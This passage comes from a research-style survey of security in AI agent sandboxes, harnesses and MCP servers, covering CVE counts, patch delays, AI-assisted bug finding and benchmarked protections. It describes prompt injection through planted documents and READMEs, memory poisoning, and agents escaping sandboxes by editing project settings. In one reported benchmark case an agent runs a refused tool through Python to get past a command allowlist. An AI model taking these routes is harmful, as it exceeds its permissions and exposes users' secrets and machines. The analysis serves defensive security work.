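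*How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024), written by a member of the team that assigns them, disputes the idea that every fix gets a number. The team assigned 863 CVE numbers across 16,514 changes between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9, a rate of about 5%. In the first round, all three members read every change and voted. A change with three votes got a CVE number, and one with two votes got a second review. Jones looks for memory errors, crashes, data leaks and similar problems, and says that a repair to a broken LED driver would never qualify. The team does not rate severity, because a flaw that is out of reach on one system may be easy to exploit on another.

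Under this policy the kernel project became the third-largest issuer of CVEs in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. In the first half of 2026, Linux had 2,308 CVEs, Microsoft had 843, and the agent harness OpenClaw was fifth with 495. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) reports these figures and says that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, thinks the Linux count reflects responsible reporting. He has an obvious interest in that view, but it is reasonable, given how differently vendors assign CVE numbers.

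The kernel project normally assigns a CVE number only after a fix is in a supported release. Its count therefore measures repairs, and an operator who installs every release already has nearly all of them. The timing of the numbers can also mislead. More than 400 kernel CVEs appeared on one Sunday in July 2026 because of a review backlog, not because the kernel had suddenly become more dangerous. Greg KH (2026) explained in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that he had spent a weekend catching up on reviews after six weeks of conferences and holidays.

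He also estimated that only about 10% of kernel CVEs concern files that a normal system uses. That would leave about 350 of the 3,500, still about 30 times the total for all five sandbox programs. Many of those 350 will be in code that a sandboxed program cannot reach, so the ratio does not measure relative risk.

### Flaws in KVM

Andronchik and Lokhmakov write that a flaw in the host kernel lets an attacker escape from a microVM only if the VMM has a flaw too. This leaves out KVM, the part of the host kernel that responds directly to the guest.

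In July 2026, after the study closed, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a KVM flaw that had gone unnoticed for about 16 years. It was in the code that maintains KVM's shadow copy of the tables a guest uses to organise its memory. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Kim's public demonstration crashes the host from inside a guest, and that he says an unreleased version takes full control of it. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks using the flaw at the time.

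The same area of KVM had other serious flaws that year. In March, an Amazon researcher reported one that let a guest crash the host and corrupt its kernel memory, according to an advisory on the Openwall security mailing list (2026). An August notice from Red Hat (2026) covers another, which stems from a mistake that dates from 2008 and became serious after a change in 2020.

None of these flaws is included in the CVE counts for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or libkrun, although the microVM products in the study all rely on KVM. The shadow-table code is a tiny part of the kernel. An operator who compared VMMs by their own CVE counts would have missed arguably the most important microVM flaws of 2026.

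### From a fix to a running product

RunC, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor developers almost always publish a flaw and its fix on the same day, so the recorded delay from publication to fix is zero. This delay is a poor measure of how quickly they work, because they keep the flaw secret until the fix is ready. gVisor's delays are negative because the fix for each of its four CVEs since 2023 was in a release between 165 and 458 days before the CVE appeared.

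Longer delays arise in the products that build on these programs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the versions that each product used by default in May 2026:

| Product | Version of the isolating program | Published fixes missing |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Current releases | None |
| Daytona | runC supplied with Docker | None |
| microsandbox | libkrun, updated every one to three months | None known, as no flaws are published |
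| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker, unchanged for 399 days | A possible escape, for at least 44 days |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, unchanged for over 471 days | A leak for at least 90 days and a possible escape for about a week |

The range of 0 to 471 days refers to the age of the version in use. The longest any of these products had gone without an available security fix was about 90 days, but nothing in Arrakis's process would have ended that delay, because its developers had written one version number into an installation script. Twelve newer releases had come out since. E2B's cloud customers may have a different version of Firecracker, but there is no public record of which one.

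Daytona's result depends on how an operator installs it. An installation that uses Ubuntu's own runC package would lack the three fixes of November 2025, because Ubuntu decided that adapting them to its older version was too intrusive. That package had also gone more than 625 days without a fix for a 2024 flaw.

The strength of a product's isolation did not predict how up to date its software was. Daytona has the weakest isolation of the five products but received runC's fixes promptly. Arrakis runs the agent inside a virtual machine but left two known flaws in that virtual machine.

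### Do vulnerabilities run out?

Installing fixes makes a program safer only if the supply of flaws is limited. According to the security researcher Dan Geer, each repair noticeably reduces what an attacker could find if vulnerabilities are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense. Repairing one flaw removes 20% of the supply if there are 5, but only 0.2% if there are 500.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) reviews evidence for and against the idea that fixing vulnerabilities leaves fewer to find. Rescorla found that the number of known vulnerabilities in the web servers Apache and IIS grew at a roughly constant rate. A shrinking supply should have slowed the discoveries, so he concluded that finding and fixing flaws may not improve security much. Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years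 and found that reports of vulnerabilities in its oldest code became significantly less frequent, although the median vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years.

Both results depend on how hard people searched. The rate of discovery could stay steady because more researchers were looking for fewer remaining flaws. It could fall only because researchers' existing methods had stopped finding new flaws, as may have happened with OpenSSL after Heartbleed. OpenBSD still had flaws that better methods could find. Carlini and colleagues report that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, found a flaw in OpenBSD network code from 1998 that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. New code also makes the rates harder to interpret, because it can add flaws as fast as people remove old ones.

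According to the theory of computation, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour. Spring and Illari concluded from this that there is no reason to think undiscovered vulnerabilities are anything but "essentially unlimited in practice". But people can still settle the question for some programs. For example, the proofs about the microkernel seL4 rule out whole classes of flaws in its verified code, if the proofs' assumptions hold.

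To settle the debate over whether the set of vulnerabilities is infinite, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a 622-line C program with 11 deliberate vulnerabilities. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module containing five more. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, which exceeds any limit for large enough k. The modules are separate components that developers could fix independently, so each flaw could have its own number under the CVE catalogue's rules. The set of vulnerabilities is therefore infinite.

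They anticipate several objections. One is that all the overflows have a single cause and should count once. They reply that CVE numbers distinguish between components, and that removing one of the five types would still leave four new flaws per run. Another is that a machine built to produce vulnerabilities reveals nothing about programmers' mistakes. They reply that the proof concerns only whether an infinite set exists, not where its members come from.

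For sandboxes, that answer is an important concession. The number of flaws in the construction grows because the amount of code grows, at five per module. If the program stopped running, the number would stay finite and someone could fix every flaw. The proof is sound on its own definitions, but it doesn't show whether a given version of Firecracker could run out of vulnerabilities. If anything, it illustrates why a component that keeps gaining code is unlikely to run out of them.

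They also stress that attackers use few published vulnerabilities. They cite estimates of 2.6% for 2019 and about 6%, and expect the share to fall as the number of published flaws grows.

### What AI bug-finding changes

For years people searched the kernel for vulnerabilities at a fairly steady pace. A member of its security list, quoted in LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, recalled that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This rose to perhaps ten a week as worthless AI-written reports arrived, and then in 2026 to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* reported that the kernel's security team had added maintainers to cope. The developer of curl, a widely used download tool, was spending hours each day on good reports written with language models.

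Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that kernel CVEs rose from about 500 for version 6.9 to 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. It emphasises that people are finding more flaws, not that the kernel contains more. Phoronix, quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), attributes the rise to AI and says most of the flaws are minor and often in old drivers.

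Greg KH's remarks make the size of the change harder to judge. In May he told the press, in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, that he saw no real increase in bug fixes. The surge in fixes may have come later, or the team may have been labelling a larger share of fixes as security issues. In July he wrote that the number of flaws found by language models was still rising and that it would take at least 18 months to work through them.

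The strongest results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000. Besides the flaw from 1998, the runs produced several dozen findings. The model also found a memory error in a VMM written in a memory-safe language. The error lets a hostile guest write to the host process's memory, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues did not name the VMM because its developers had not yet fixed it. MITRE's record of the Firecracker flaw, published on the same day, lists Anthropic as the finder but doesn't mention a model, and neither source links that flaw to the one in the unnamed VMM.

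TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Finding flaws in source code is a different task from breaking out of a live sandbox. In SandboxEscapeBench, a test described in Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, every successful escape used a known misconfiguration or a published vulnerability.

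A simple calculation shows why better searching matters most for large programs. Suppose a program has n flaws and a searcher finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Program with 5 flaws | Program with 500 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | Almost 100% |

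When p rises from 0.1% to 1%, the large program goes from probably surviving the search to almost certainly failing, while the small one remains fairly safe. At 10%, the small program is at serious risk too. Having few flaws protects a program only while each flaw is hard to find. The calculation also puts Geer's question in practical terms. At p = 1%, repairing one of 5 flaws lowers the searcher's chance of finding a flaw from 4.9% to 3.9%, but repairing one of 500 makes almost no difference.

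Real searches are not independent. A searcher who lacks a skill that all the flaws require, such as reasoning about several processor cores at once, will miss them all. Suppose half of all searchers find each flaw with probability 2% and the other half find nothing. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a random searcher finds something in the program with 500 flaws falls from 99% to 50%. The chance for the program with 5 flaws hardly changes. Related flaws have a similar effect, because someone who notices one badly handled mount in runC will probably notice the next.

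Repeated runs of the same model also overlap in the bugs they find. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, because otherwise hundreds of copies might report the same bug. A thousand runs therefore find fewer distinct bugs than a thousand independent attempts would. The overlap can help defenders who search with the same model as the attackers and search first, because they will tend to find the flaws that the attackers would have found. But a speaker quoted in the May press report warned that when one person finds a bug with AI, a hundred others have found it too. A defender who waits to report or repair such a flaw can't assume that it is still secret.

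So far, defenders have been finding flaws much faster than they fix them. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 as of 22 May 2026, of which 97 had patches. By 2 November the total was 5,087, and Anthropic (2026) knew of 629 patches. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

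Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withholds the details behind these numbers and asks readers to trust it, and he rejected the claim that its model finds flaws better than others do. The security company VulnCheck calculated in September that only 10.5% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed had reached its public list. Part of this gap is deliberate, because people check each finding before reporting it and Anthropic follows the usual practice of waiting up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. Until the details are public, outsiders cannot tell how many of the remaining findings are real.

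Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can turn known but not yet widely patched vulnerabilities into exploits. A product like Arrakis, which in May 2026 had two unfixed flaws described in public advisories, was therefore at risk from known flaws as well as undiscovered ones.

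## What goes wrong in the code that runs the agent and its tools?

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories (notices that describe a vulnerability and usually its fix) that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. By comparison, the five sandbox programs that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied had 11 CVEs in two years. Part of the difference is due to the attention OpenClaw drew from security researchers after it became famous within weeks. The rest probably comes from the work a harness does.

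### The parts of a harness

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. Each had some way of handling the same seven jobs: running the loop, communicating with the model, executing tools, managing memory, checking permissions, coordinating several agents and loading extensions.

In OpenClaw, a message from a service such as Telegram or Slack arrives at a channel adapter, which checks the sender against a list of permitted people. The adapter hands the message to the gateway, a central server that authenticates the other components and carries messages between them. The agent runtime then assembles the model's context from an instruction file, the text of installed skills and the earlier conversation. The runtime can read a file itself when the model requests one, but a request to run a command on the user's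 machine goes back through the gateway to a separate process there. This process compares the command with a list of approved commands, checks whether the user has approved it, and runs it.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that text an attacker gets into an agent's long-term memory can keep influencing its decisions long after the web page or email it came from is gone.

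A harness usually runs with the user's full rights because operating systems give a program the rights of whoever starts it. Removing some of those rights is hard when the agent's job is to edit the user's files, run their compilers and log in to their accounts, and nobody knows beforehand which of these a task will need. OpenClaw can run commands in a Docker container, but commands run outside the container have full access to the user's files and processes. Third-party skills have the same trust as the user's own instructions.

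### From 100 lines to a million

The line counts below come from different sources and are only roughly comparable.

| Harness | Lines of code | Date | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | About 100 | July 2026 | Its own Python code, without the libraries it uses |
| Nanobot | Under 6,000 | 2026 | The core loop |
| Claude Code | About 512,000 | March 2026 | Almost 2,000 TypeScript files |
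| Codex | About 1.1 million | July 2026 | The main Rust source tree, to an order of magnitude |

The figures for Mini-SWE-Agent and Codex come from Barbaste and colleagues, and the one for Nanobot comes from Pirch and colleagues. The Claude Code figure comes from press reports, cited in *SDAD* (2026), about source code that Anthropic accidentally published. By these counts, Codex is about 13 times the size of the VMM Firecracker. Much of a large harness draws the user interface or adapts requests to different model providers, so an attacker may have little use for flaws there. But if that code shares a process with the permission checks, an attacker can use a serious enough flaw in it to bypass them.

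Most of this code isn't necessary for completing tasks. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in the same range as harnesses a thousand times larger, although the models and dates differ. Its only safety features are limits on cost and the number of steps. It runs whatever the model requests, yet it would do well in a count of security advisories because it has no command-approval code that could contain vulnerabilities. It is a reasonable choice only inside a sandbox that someone else has secured.

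Barbaste and colleagues report that none of the eleven harnesses uses a general-purpose framework for building agents. Each team wrote its own loop, so neither mistakes nor fixes in one product spread to the others through a shared library.

Harness code also reaches users soon after developers write it. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for the code editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line tool. They call this "hyper-churn". In their data, the two older projects had just as many code changes per day, so the harnesses differ mainly in how quickly changes reach users. The median review of a proposed change took less than four hours, and about 30% of changes were bug fixes.

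Researchers ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as much computation but did not solve significantly more tasks. Every release where they documented a decline had passed the project's automated tests. The experiment did not measure security, but tests can miss security flaws in the same way. One of OpenClaw's tests passed only if a flaw was present.

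### Where OpenClaw's advisories fall

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy engine | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other interfaces | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most advisories and the most severe ones, with 7 critical and 47 high. The container boundary had 2 critical and 14 high, a similar proportion of its total. A flaw in the gateway is dangerous because every other component relies on it to decide which connections are genuine. In one case, three flaws, none rated critical on its own, together let a tool call from the model lead to unrestricted commands on the user's machine. The gateway could send its access token to an address the model had supplied, and anyone with that token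 could change the rules on which commands needed approval.

Of the 35 OpenClaw channel advisories known in February, 13 had the same cause. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and developers wrote a separate adapter for each. Several adapters recognised permitted senders by a display name or username, which people can change, instead of the permanent account number. An outsider could therefore pass the check by taking a permitted person's name. The Telegram adapter had an automated test confirming that usernames worked, and the developers had to reverse that test when they fixed the flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws.

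OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them. Anyone who could influence those settings could give a container access to sensitive host directories or to Docker's control interface, which amounts to control of the host. Docker itself worked as intended. The repair added 691 lines and removed 6. It includes a list of forbidden directories, so a container can still be given any sensitive directory that the list omits.

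The low count of advisories for the model's context understates the risk, because advisories normally describe flaws that developers can repair, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads isn't one of them. Skills can also cause harm without a flaw in the harness. One skill that claimed to provide financial data consisted mainly of instructions to install a missing program, which was malware. The agent could pass these instructions to its user with the same authority as its own advice.

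### Code size or position?

In Suwansathit and colleagues' figures, two-thirds of the advisories are for the gateway, channel input and command policy engine, which decide whether a connection, sender or command is permitted. The code's position seems to matter more than its size, since a similar number of mistakes in the code that formats replies would have produced far fewer advisories. The paper does not give line counts for the components, so readers cannot check directly whether larger components have more advisories.

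Size still had an effect, because each of the fifteen adapters had its own check, and developers could choose the wrong kind of name in any of them. The number of places where code makes a permission decision may be a better guide to risk than the number of lines. Developers fixed the channel flaws mostly by deleting code, but had to add hundreds of lines to protect the container boundary.

The ranking also depends on where researchers look. In February, the command policy engine had the most advisories, 46 of 190. By April, researchers had reported 81 more flaws in the gateway and 84 more in the channels, and the policy engine had fallen to third.

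*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about causes from different evidence, 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. It identified 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. Access control accounted for 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data for 18.4%, and injection, in which a program treats untrusted input as instructions, for 16.7%. The paper concluded that these were recurring failures at trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts with different levels of trust, rather than isolated bugs.

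Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit the reported weaknesses. For example, one user wrote that OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, which might be due to a flaw in the code, a careless setting or a mistake by the model. The Reddit posts produced about two weaknesses each and the GitHub issues about one, so the percentages give more weight to users' accounts than to developers' records. Some of the issues may also describe the same flaws as the advisories. Even so, both studies support looking for the shared cause of a group of flaws before fixing them one at a time.

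### Approving commands by their text

OpenClaw's command policy engine tries to determine from a command's text whether the user has approved it. A shell then interprets the same text by its own rules. If the two interpretations differ, the shell can run a command the user did not approve.

Developers fixed three flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February 2026. In the first, the checker treated some pieces of text as separate when the shell joins them, which could hide a second command inside a harmless one. The second involved programs that contain many tools under a single name. Approving such a program for one tool could also approve the others, including a shell that runs any command. In the third, the checker refused a dangerous option only when its name was written in full, although the program also accepted abbreviations.

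Each repair adds one more rule to the checker, and for the programs that contain many tools, the developers had to write a new module. A complete checker would need to reproduce the rules of the shell and of every approved program, and any change to those rules could make it wrong. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that a checker interpret commands as the shell does and refuse anything it cannot interpret with certainty. A gap in the checker then interrupts the agent instead of causing a security breach. A harness can also avoid the shell by starting a program directly with a separate list of arguments. The checker then no longer has to match the shell's interpretation, but the program still interprets the arguments in its own way.

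Even a checker that interprets every command correctly cannot determine what some commands will do. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a programming task in which planted documents falsely described an unauthorised checking tool as necessary. The harness, Qwen Code, refused to run the tool because it was not on the list of permitted commands. The agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. Python can start almost any other program, so permission to run Python is permission to run nearly anything. The sandbox therefore has to limit what Python can do.

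### Vulnerabilities in MCP servers

An MCP server on the user's machine normally runs as a child process of the harness. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that the server runs as the local user and inherits that user's files and environment, which may include passwords. A remote MCP server is a web service that anyone on the internet can call unless its developer adds a login.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE catalogue for MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Only 24 of the 119 records found were relevant and complete, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings in computing. Of these, 14 were rated critical and 7 high. Eleven flaws were in servers, eight in clients (the programs that connect to servers) and five in the software kits developers use to build MCP programs. In 18 of the 24, the program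 failed to check its input properly before using it in a sensitive operation. The share of severe flaws may be high partly because people are more likely to request CVE numbers for serious problems, and the paper cautions that the sample is small.

Three of the critical flaws were in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to source code. The server passed some values from the agent to Git without checking them, and Git could interpret them as options that changed its behavior. As in command approval, two programs interpreted the same input differently. Another of the three flaws was in the check that should have confined the server to one project. An attacker who planted text where the agent would read it could use either flaw to make the server a confused deputy.

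Padilla tested servers running on the public internet in July 2026. He confirmed 640, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities, so at most about 16% of the tested servers had one. He also found 687 tools that offered shell commands without access controls. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access to web services, though some of these may use another kind of login or offer only public information and need none.

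Within three days, 41.6% of the servers Padilla had confirmed in one round were gone. He takes this as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review. It might also mean that many were short-lived experiments, in which case a typical server in the sample matters less than one a company relies on. Only 19 of the 68 vulnerabilities were fully public when he wrote, so outsiders could not yet check most of them.

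*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It used automatic tools to examine the code of 222 MCP servers written in Python and found at least one possible weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. Like Ruohonen and colleagues' warnings about 46% of Python packages, these findings are suspicious patterns and don't prove that a flaw can be exploited. Padilla's tests are better evidence of how many servers an outsider could attack at once, while *MCP-in-SoS* gives a better idea of how much code needs a review.

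### Do built-in protections work?

Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security features, which gives 400 combinations. They confirmed that the feature was present in 205 and absent in 83. The other 112 remained unknown, including more than half of the combinations for closed-source products. Of the 205 confirmed features, 109 (53%) were off by default. However, one of the ten features is automatic approval, which reduces security and is better left off. Excluding it, 83 of 175 confirmed features (47%) were off by default.

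They then tested nine of the features on six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all using the same model, GLM-5.2. Each of the 23 tasks combined a legitimate user request with planted material that encouraged harmful actions, such as uploading a secret or deleting protected files. After each of the 2,500 trials, automatic checks recorded which parts of the user's request the agent had completed and which harmful effects had occurred. The table gives the share of checks that were positive without and with each protection.

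| Protection | Harmful effects, off → on | User's task, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of risky actions | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
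| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Protections reduced usefulness most when they blocked something the task needed. Nearly all of the loss from switching off the network came from steps that required a connection, such as downloading a package. In one task, installing a package also triggered a hidden upload to the attacker, and blocking the network stopped both. An egress proxy that permitted only the package registry might have allowed the installation while stopping the upload.

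Some protections made the agent more useful. When given a list of forbidden commands, two harnesses stopped copying a secret signing key into reports that were not supposed to contain it, so more of the reports met the user's requirements. Treating a project as untrusted did not make the agent less useful in four of the five harnesses compared. The fifth, Gemini CLI, would not start, which lowered the average to 80%.

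The averages hide large differences between products. Limits on file locations reduced harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in the open-source harness gptme, but made almost no difference in Claude Code or Qwen Code. Codex has an operating-system sandbox, which can also restrict the programs that a command starts. A limit that covers only the harness's file-editing tools would leave those programs unrestricted, which may explain the failures. Users can't tell which kind of limit a product has from the term "path restrictions" alone.

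Requiring approval for actions also worked unevenly across harnesses. With approval on, harmful effects still occurred in 82% of checks for Codex but in none for Qwen Code, although the agent in Qwen Code completed only half of the user's task. A second language model answered the approval requests using the same criteria for every harness, so the difference probably comes mostly from which actions each harness submitted. Real users might answer differently, especially after many requests.

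These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the protections, because each protection was tested on different tasks, between two and four of them, and the starting rates differ widely. Results with another model could also differ. Zhu and colleagues used the same planted material whether a protection was on or off, so they did not adapt the attacks to each protection. An attacker who knew which commands a harness refused could look for another way to express them, as researchers did with OpenClaw. The 1.3% for lists of forbidden commands therefore probably understates the risk.

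## How do agent stacks differ from conventional software?

Many of the flaws in harnesses and MCP servers were already familiar in the 1990s, such as passing on input without checking it or identifying users by a name that anyone can take. Those who think agents need different defences usually argue that an agent decides at run time what to ask of privileged code, edits files that trusted programs later act on, starts with broad rights, and relies on a harness made of new, quickly changing code, some of it written by AI. All four have precedents, but the old remedies don't always work for agents.

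### Requests that nobody wrote in advance

Developers finish a web server's code before anyone installs it, so an operator can record which system calls it makes and write a seccomp filter that permits only those. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about Android apps. A developer lists the permissions the app needs, and an analyst can compare the code with that list. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the model in effect writes a new program for each task.

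In one example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The agent needs permission to open that page and write in one box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent should now lose its permission to write, and it must read a discussion that strangers may have joined. The system could clear the agent's context before working out the new permissions, which is safe but discards everything the agent has learned. If the system keeps the context, it has to work out the permissions from text that an attacker may have planted.

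Permissions may also have to change during a task. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent that installs packages and then runs tests. The installation needs network access, but the tests should not have it. In Sandlock, a process sandbox for Linux, the kernel passes selected system calls to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can cut off the network when the test runner starts.

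This flexibility adds privileged code that hostile input can reach. The supervisor handles calls that open files, make connections and start programs, and code in the sandbox chooses the arguments to those calls. One thread could request a connection to a permitted address while another changes the address in memory after the supervisor has checked it. Sandlock prevents this by copying the address once, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of Rust in total, which is small compared with a container runtime, but a fixed filter needs no supervisor.

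Kernels have long handled unpredictable requests. Time-sharing computers ran whatever their users wrote, and browsers run code from every site a user visits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which shares several authors with the work by Christodorescu and colleagues, draws this comparison. Any trusted code that an agent can reach must withstand deliberate misuse, just as a kernel must safely handle arbitrary system calls from a hostile process.

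Attackers have also used text to steer conventional software. They used to type fragments of database commands into web forms, and careless websites ran them. Developers solved this with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's values separately, so that a value cannot become a command. Language models lack an equivalent because they receive instructions and data as one stream of tokens. Developers can mark part of the stream as data, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got round such markers.

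A complete ban on following instructions found in data would also make agents less useful, since they have to learn from tool documentation and follow links. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent following such instructions to a web page that loads scripts from other sites. The browser records which site each script came from and can confine the script to a frame with few rights. Most agents have no reliable record of who wrote an instruction once it is in the context, and no equivalent of the frame to limit what the instruction can cause.

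### Project files that become commands

A coding agent has to write to the project's directory, so its sandbox normally allows that and blocks writes elsewhere. The security company Pillar Security found that this rule protects less than it seems to. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises the company's attacks on four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. A project directory contains settings as well as source code, and some settings name programs to run. The code editor and its extensions read these settings outside the sandbox, with the user's full rights. An agent can therefore put a command in one of these settings without breaking any sandbox rule, and the command later runs on the host.

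Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later use. Four of the seven attacks they list clearly fit that description. The other three exploited a sandbox profile that allowed whatever it did not forbid, a command that the harness approved by name regardless of its arguments, and a connection to Docker's control service, which runs outside the sandbox.

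By July 2026 developers had fixed five of the seven flaws. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity as valid but downgraded them because an attacker would first need to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. Pillar sells a product that monitors such handovers, so it has an interest in presenting them as a general problem, but the fixes confirm that the individual flaws were real.

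Files that run automatically have long provided a way to escape restricted environments. NVIDIA recommends blocking writes outside the workspace partly because a shell runs its start-up files automatically. This would not have stopped the four project-file attacks, because they used files inside the workspace. For years, developers have kept settings that can run code in their projects, assuming that a colleague wrote them and someone reviewed them. With an agent, text from a stranger can lead to a change in those settings, which the code editor applies almost immediately.

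The same pattern appears in the automated pipelines that test and deploy software, where the authority involved is much greater. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a sandboxed agent that can edit a pipeline's scripts and start the pipeline, which runs with production credentials the agent never had. The pattern can also occur inside a harness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in which ChatGPT's macOS app saved instructions from a malicious document in its memory feature and followed them in later conversations.

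If the policy is that an agent's commands must not run outside the sandbox, the trusted computing base (TCB) includes every program outside the sandbox that acts on files the agent can edit. On a developer's computer, these may include the editor, its extensions, Git and the build tools. Counting the lines of code in the VMM and the kernel misses these programs. Moving the agent into a microVM does not remove the editor from the TCB if the editor runs on the host and opens the same directory.

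### Rights that the agent already has

An agent can often do serious harm without escaping its sandbox. Goel models an agent as a language model, tools, an execution environment and the authority that environment carries. The danger comes when this authority exceeds what the task requires and the tools pass it on. Suppose a coding agent runs in a container whose environment variables hold access keys. Every shell command inherits those keys. A sentence planted in a README file can therefore lead the agent to run a command that sends them to an attacker, even though every component works as designed.

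Goel ran four such scenarios ten times each on a simple GPT-5.1 agent with five tools. Without protections, the agent used a shell in 4 of 10 runs where file tools would have been enough, and followed planted instructions in 9 of 10. In the two scenarios involving secrets, one with environment variables and one with a pipeline script, it behaved unsafely in all 10 runs of each.

These samples are tiny, and 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. The scenarios were also built to provoke the behaviour, and unnecessary use of a shell is not harmful in itself. The experiment shows that the behaviour is easy to produce, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

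*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agent products and lists which security principles each one violated. All eleven let information flow somewhere it should not have gone, six involved excessive privileges, and only two involved tampering with the trusted computing base. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so these counts do not show how common each violation is in general. In one case, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had overlooked a common network diagnostic tool. A smaller kernel or hypervisor would not have stopped that attack.

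Ambient authority is as old as Unix, and Saltzer and Schroeder were already responding to it in 1975 with the principle of least privilege. Agents make spare authority easier to use. A backup program may have the right to read every file on a machine, but its code only copies them, and an attacker needs a flaw in that code to make it do anything else. With an agent, a persuasive sentence or a vague request from its own user can be enough. In Goel's example, a company assistant works under its own account with broad access, so an employee who cannot open a repository can ask the assistant what is in it.

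### Young code, partly written by AI

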